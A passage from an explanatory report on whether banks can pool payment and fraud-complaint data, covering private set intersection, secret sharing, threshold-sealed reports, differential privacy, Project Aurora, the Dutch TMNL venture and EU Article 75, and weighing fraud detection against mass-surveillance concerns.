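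Banks can mix a secret key into the formula. This stops outsiders, but whoever holds the key can still make the list. Codes also leave the pattern of payments intact. Suppose an employee of the pooling company knows that his former wife paid a dentist €340 on March 3 and a garage €615 on March 9. Probably only one code in the pool is linked to both payments, and once he finds it he can see all her other payments. Project Aurora, the BIS Innovation Hub's test of pooled payment monitoring, notes that encrypted personal data may likewise count only as pseudonymous, not anonymous, because someone with the key or the right outside information can trace it back to a person.

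### Comparing lists and adding up complaints

**Private set intersection** lets two banks find the accounts that appear on both their lists. Each learns nothing else about the other's list except its length. One common version has three steps:

1. Each bank scrambles every account number on its list with its own secret key and sends the result to the other bank.
2. Each bank scrambles the list it has received a second time, with its own key, and sends it back.
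3. The order of the two scramblings doesn't matter, so an account on both lists ends up with the same code, and the banks look for matches.

Neither bank can test guesses on its own computers, as it could with plain hashes, because it would need the other bank's key.

If 220 of the heating-oil victims complain to the eight sending banks, each bank receives about 27 complaints, which name about 20 of the 40 mule accounts. Two banks that compared their lists would find about ten accounts in common. They would also find some honest payees, such as a big energy company that customers of both banks are in dispute with. The main weakness is that a dishonest bank can add accounts to its list out of curiosity and see which ones match. Limits on list length and occasional audits would make that harder.

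**Secure multi-party computation** lets several banks calculate something from their combined data without showing that data to one another. Suppose three banks have received three, five and two complaints about the same account, and want to learn only the total. Each bank picks three random-looking numbers whose sum ends in its own count, written with three digits (003 for the first bank). It keeps one and gives one to each of the other banks.

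| | Given to bank A | Given to bank B | Given to bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A, with 3 complaints | 412 | 705 | 886 |
| Bank B, with 5 complaints | 120 | 951 | 934 |
| Bank C, with 2 complaints | 638 | 27 | 337 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | 170 | 683 | 157 |

Each bank announces only the last line of its column. The three results add up to 1,010. The last three digits, 010, give the total of ten complaints, and no bank has seen another's count.

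The total can still reveal individual banks' counts. If banks B and C share their counts, they can subtract their combined seven complaints from the total and learn that bank A had three. If the total is one, the bank that received that complaint learns that no other bank has any. The method also provides no way to check whether a bank entered its true count. Adding counts takes little computing, but searching 500,000 payments for patterns this way takes much more, as well as many more rounds of messages.

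In **federated learning**, which Swift tested with 13 banks, each bank keeps its own records and sends changes to a shared model. An attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the original data from those changes. Banks can reduce this risk by adding up their changes through secret shares, as in the table, so that nobody sees any one bank's contribution.

### Reports that stay sealed until someone else agrees

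Victims of sexual assault often face a similar dilemma. Someone who fears disbelief or retaliation if they are the only accuser may say nothing, and other victims of the same person may stay silent for the same reason. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that an intermediary hold such an allegation and forward it only if someone else accuses the same person. Callisto, a US nonprofit, built such a system for college students. Users enter something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a social media profile, and if two users enter the same one, a legal counselor contacts them.

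Fraud victims have less reason to fear being the first to report, but banks are in a similar position. Singapore's COSMIC platform lets a bank share information only once a customer has crossed set thresholds, so its weakest suspicions are never shared. A sealed system would let a bank submit a weak suspicion at little risk to the customer, because nobody could read it until other banks had named the same account.

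Software can do the intermediary's job by locking each report until a second report names the same account. It turns the reported account number into a line on a graph, and the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is the key to the report. Each report carries one random point on its line. Any number of lines pass through a single point, so one point gives no clue to the key, but two reports about the same account supply two points, which are enough to draw the line and unlock both reports. A curve that takes three or five points to draw raises the threshold to three or five reports. Account numbers are easy to guess, so a separate server with its own secret has to help compute each line. Otherwise, anyone could draw the line for a guessed account number and unlock the reports about it.

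If each heating-oil victim has a 55% chance of complaining to a bank, a threshold of three complaints would unseal about 39 of the 40 mule accounts. A threshold of five would unseal 30, and a threshold of eight only four. A low threshold also unseals honest payees with a few unhappy customers, and a large energy company would pass any fixed threshold within days, so the threshold should rise with the size of the payee. Anthropic's Clio uses a similar threshold to hide clusters with too few users from analysts.

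Sealing has two other drawbacks. Nobody can investigate a sealed complaint, even if it alone contains enough evidence to stop a crew. Someone who wanted to open the file on a neighbor could submit the remaining complaints needed to unseal it, unless each one had to come with a confirmed payment.

The European Commission included a simple threshold of this kind in its 2023 proposal for a payments regulation. A bank could share a payee's account number with other banks once two of its own customers had reported a fraudulent transfer to that account. In the heating-oil case, about 32 of the 40 mule accounts would eventually meet that test at one or more banks. If the eight banks could count sealed complaints jointly, practically all 40 would reach two. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025.

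### Hiding one person in a count

Many uses of pooled data need only counts, but even a count can expose someone. If a village's figure for romance scams rises from zero to one in the week after a widower visited the police station, his neighbors can guess that he was the victim.

Differential privacy protects him by adding random noise to each count before anyone publishes it. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon, or ε. Adding or removing any one report can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is 2.7 for ε = 1 and 1.1 for ε = 0.1. A smaller ε therefore gives more privacy. The usual noise is as likely to be negative as positive, and the chance that it exceeds a value t is

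½ × e^(−εt)

The state fraud office in the earlier example receives about four reports a week from each of 50 towns, so eight weeks of data give 400 counts. Each report falls into only one count, so noise of this size protects it across the whole table. Someone who files three reports gets weaker protection, equivalent to an ε three times as large. The largest of the 400 noise values averages about (ln 200 + 0.58) / ε, which is 6 at ε = 1 and almost 60 at ε = 0.1.

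| Setting | Highest that a neighbor's 50% suspicion can rise | Largest noise among 400 counts | Count at which a town raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 0 | 14 |
| ε = 1 | 73% | 6 | 15 |
| ε = 0.5 | 62% | 12 | 22 |
| ε = 0.1 | 52% | 59 | 87 |

The figures in the last column are set to keep the chance of any false alarm over the eight weeks at about 5%. With ε = 1, the office loses almost nothing, because the noise is smaller than the ordinary variation in the counts. With ε = 0.1, a town would need more than 20 times its usual number of reports to stand out. A town that sent 12 reports, eight more than usual, would not stand out, because noise alone would add eight or more to about 90 of the 400 counts.

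The noise doesn't grow with the count, so strong privacy has little effect on large totals. An office can use ε = 0.1 to check whether a scam with 5,000 reports a week is still spreading, but that much noise would make a small new campaign hard to detect.

The amount of noise also depends on who adds it. If each of eight banks added its own noise to every town's count, the combined noise would be about 2.8 times as large as if it were added once to the total. The banks could instead use secret shares to compute the total and then add noise once. Either way, differential privacy can't help name a mule account, because it limits how much any published result can depend on one person.

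### Tests on payment data

The US and UK governments ran prize challenges for privacy technology in 2022 and 2023, with one track on financial crime. A simulated payment network held synthetic payments supplied by Swift, and simulated banks held information about the accounts. Teams had to train a detector on both without either side seeing the other's records. Separate teams then tried to extract private data from the leading entries, which most tests of pooling don't include. The competition could show that private training was feasible, but the detectors judged one payment at a time, so it didn't test whether they could connect 40 mule accounts to one crew.

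Project Aurora, which also used synthetic data, came closer to testing that. The team first tried to encrypt everything with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. The encrypted payments were too large for the team's machines, which had up to 70 gigabytes of memory. So the team encrypted only the personal details and had each institution add noise to its payment data before sharing it. The team compared four arrangements.

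| Arrangement | What each institution shares | Launderers found | False alarms, compared with institutions working alone with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool per country | Protected records, within its country | About 60% | Close to 80% fewer |
| One international pool | Protected records, with every country | About 75% | 80% fewer |
| National pools with a shared model | Protected records at home, model updates abroad | About 70% | Over 75% fewer |
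| No pool, only a shared model | Model updates | Slightly under 70% | 40% fewer |

The most private arrangement, in which no payment record left an institution, found almost as many launderers as the national pools with a shared model. But it produced about three times as many false alarms as the international pool and could miss the links between launderers. Those links matter most to someone trying to identify a campaign and not just a list of odd accounts.

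The team discussed how an attacker might recover data from each arrangement but didn't measure how much could leak. It also didn't test private set intersection or secure multi-party computation, the two methods that seem best suited to matching banks' lists.

### The Dutch banks' joint company

Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) was the most ambitious real attempt at pooling described here. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded it in July 2020. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly. TMNL would look for unusual patterns that no single bank could see and alert the banks concerned.

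In a pilot, the banks pooled one batch of data covering a year of transactions, according to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*. The banks planned for their compliance officers to exchange the names of organizations suspected of belonging to a larger scheme and to build one detection model together instead of five. In 2021 TMNL and the Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports, searched for underground banking networks. The search produced about 275 alerts, and the unit and the banking association said almost 95% were worth investigating.

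That is a remarkable figure, given that banks close about 95% of their ordinary alerts without filing a report. But "worth investigating" is a weaker standard than proof of a crime, and the pilot looked for one known type of network with the agency's help. The pilot doesn't show how many networks the search missed, or how well TMNL would have found unfamiliar campaigns.

TMNL's legal position was uncertain from the start. In January 2021 the Raad van State advised the government to drop a provision permitting joint monitoring from a draft law. The government kept the provision but published changes to it in October 2022. Private customers' payments under €100 would stay out of the pool. The banking association estimated that this would remove 60% to 70% of private customers' transaction data but only about 5% of all transactions. TMNL would have to encrypt personal data and replace names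 with pseudonyms. Each bank would have to judge every alert for itself, and TMNL could use only algorithms whose results people could follow and check.

The government conceded in *Reactie aanbevelingen wetenschapstoets wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*, a reply to an academic review of the bill, that the €100 limit would make monitoring less effective, partly because criminals could split large payments into small ones. Under that limit, the heating-oil crew's $480 payments would have stayed in the pool, but payments of $90 would have been left out.

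The finance minister accepted the privacy criticism and acknowledged that the pilots had gone well but didn't conclusively prove that the method worked, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister van Financiën* (2022), a letter to parliament. Joint monitoring in this form didn't yet exist in any country, so its effectiveness would partly have to be proven in practice.

In early 2024 EU negotiators agreed on an anti-money-laundering regulation that allowed data sharing only about higher-risk customers, while TMNL, the Dutch banks' joint anti-money-laundering company, used data on customers of every risk level. Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire* (2024), an article by a compliance adviser, argued that TMNL had operated without a legal basis from the start. O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*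 (2024) reported that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the regulation. The Dutch financial intelligence unit thought they had acted too soon, according to O'Donoghue's *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL* (2024).

TMNL said it had so far monitored only corporate customers, according to Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*. TMNL's work therefore provides little evidence on whether pooling household payments can expose scams like the heating-oil fraud.

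### What EU law will allow from 2027

Article 75 of the European Union's new regulation, *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), permits a narrower kind of pooling from July 10, 2027. A Dutch government comparison, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, describes how Article 75 differs from the Dutch bill.

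| | Dutch bill | Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | Any firm in the EU with anti-money-laundering duties, and public authorities |
| Whose data | All customers, except for private payments under €100 | Higher-risk customers, and those a firm must examine further to judge their risk |
| What data | Transactions, but not reports of unusual ones | Customer details, transactions, company owners and suspicions |
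| Check before the start | None required | Supervisors verify the safeguards and the data protection assessment |
| Evaluation | Within five years | After eight years |

Firms that share information must record each exchange. They must assess another firm's information themselves before using it to refuse or drop a customer, and they can't share the output of an AI system unless people have adequately overseen it. They need the financial intelligence unit's consent to share a suspicion that a firm has already reported.

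In some ways Article 75 is broader than the Dutch plan, because a bank could pool information with a crypto exchange in another country. But like COSMIC, it excludes the weakest signals, because a bank has no grounds to share information about an account that doesn't yet look risky. The provision for customers who need further examination could let banks share some of those signals. If complaints from two victims are enough to justify a closer look at a mule account, the bank that holds it could presumably share details of its payments, including those from victims who never complained.

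The scope of that provision is still unsettled. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, announced that it would write joint guidelines on Article 75 with the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. Some financial intelligence units and banks are also trying out closer cooperation under existing law by exchanging information about specific cases, according to *Brief van de ministers van Financiën en van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), a letter from the Dutch ministers of finance and of justice and security to parliament.

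### Court rulings and recent changes in the law

European courts have repeatedly objected to collecting data on everyone to catch a few. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of all their customers' communications. In *Privacy International* (2020), it ruled against the indiscriminate transfer of such records to security agencies. The same year, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data from different agencies to look for welfare fraud. None of these cases concerned bank payments, but the Raad van State cited all three against TMNL.

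In September 2025, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board, the Court of Justice held that pseudonymous data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying the people in it. It remains personal data for an organization that can identify them. A pooling company that received only pseudonymous records, without the key, might therefore have fewer data protection duties, but the banks that sent the records would still have to justify sharing them.

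The European Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the EU's general data protection law in November 2025. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, has since worked on a compromise text that also covers cases where the recipient passes the data to a third party who could identify people. Those cases matter for fraud because an alert is useful only if it eventually reaches a bank that can match the code to a person.

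The UK has gone further in allowing sharing. Since January 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act has protected banks and some other firms from claims for breach of confidence when they share customer information to fight economic crime, either directly or through an intermediary. But a firm must either be answering a request or have concerns serious enough to restrict or refuse the customer, so one bank again has to become suspicious first.

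The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed another obstacle. Under the ordinary "legitimate interests" rule, a company that uses personal data must weigh its reasons against the interests of the people the data describes. The Act drops this balancing test when the purpose is to detect, investigate or prevent crime, though the use must still be necessary. Most of the Act's data protection changes took effect in February 2026. UK banks therefore have an easier legal route to pooling complaints than EU banks, but their customers have one fewer safeguard.

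### Was it mass surveillance?

Both sides of the Dutch dispute relied on the fact that payments in a laundering network look ordinary one by one, so nobody can decide in advance which ones to leave out. The government argued that the pool therefore had to include nearly everyone, while Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, argued that this made the plan amount to mass surveillance by private companies. The authority compared it to frisking every payment to find the small percentage connected to laundering.

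It also objected that customers whom the banks classed as high-risk, rightly or wrongly, could become "unbankable", with an expensive court case as their only remedy. It warned that data on ethnicity or religion could lead to discrimination, and that a system built to fight money laundering might later be used for other purposes. The Raad van State added that launderers could move to banks outside the scheme, and that the financial intelligence unit already lacked the staff to process the reports it received.

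Supporters replied that the law already makes each bank monitor all its customers' payments, so pooling would only let banks do together what they already do separately. Criminals spread their activity over several banks because they know each one sees only part of it. Pooling could also clear innocent customers, since a payment that looks odd to one bank may make sense beside another bank's records. Bruna Szego, who chairs the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, calls fighting financial crime and protecting personal data complementary priorities, according to the GCFFC, a coalition against financial crime.

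Pooling would give a view that no single bank has, as its supporters say, but one database of almost everyone's payments is more dangerous than five separate ones, because a single leak or new law would expose all of it. Whether that danger is worth accepting depends on how much more crime the pool would reveal. The evidence on this is thin, and comes from promising pilots and tests on synthetic data. The fairest comparison in those tests, Project Hertha, found five percentage points more illicit accounts. That is a weak case for pooling every household's payments, but the case for pooling complaints is much stronger, because people who report a payee expect their bank to act, and sealed reports or private matching would expose few other people.

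Better cryptography doesn't prevent a system from being used for new purposes. Banks that can privately count complaints about an account could use the same software to count donations to a political party. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced that it would check photos being uploaded to its online storage against known images of child abuse. Apple would have been able to see the matching images only after about 30 matches. Critics said a government could demand that Apple add other kinds of images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

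Only rules on which questions the banks may ask, and an independent check of those questions, can prevent that. Article 75 supplies some of this by limiting sharing to money laundering, the crimes behind it and terrorist financing, and by letting supervisors order an independent audit. It also bars participants from passing on what they receive, with a few exceptions. The exception for requests from police and courts is the most likely way for a fraud pool to acquire other uses.
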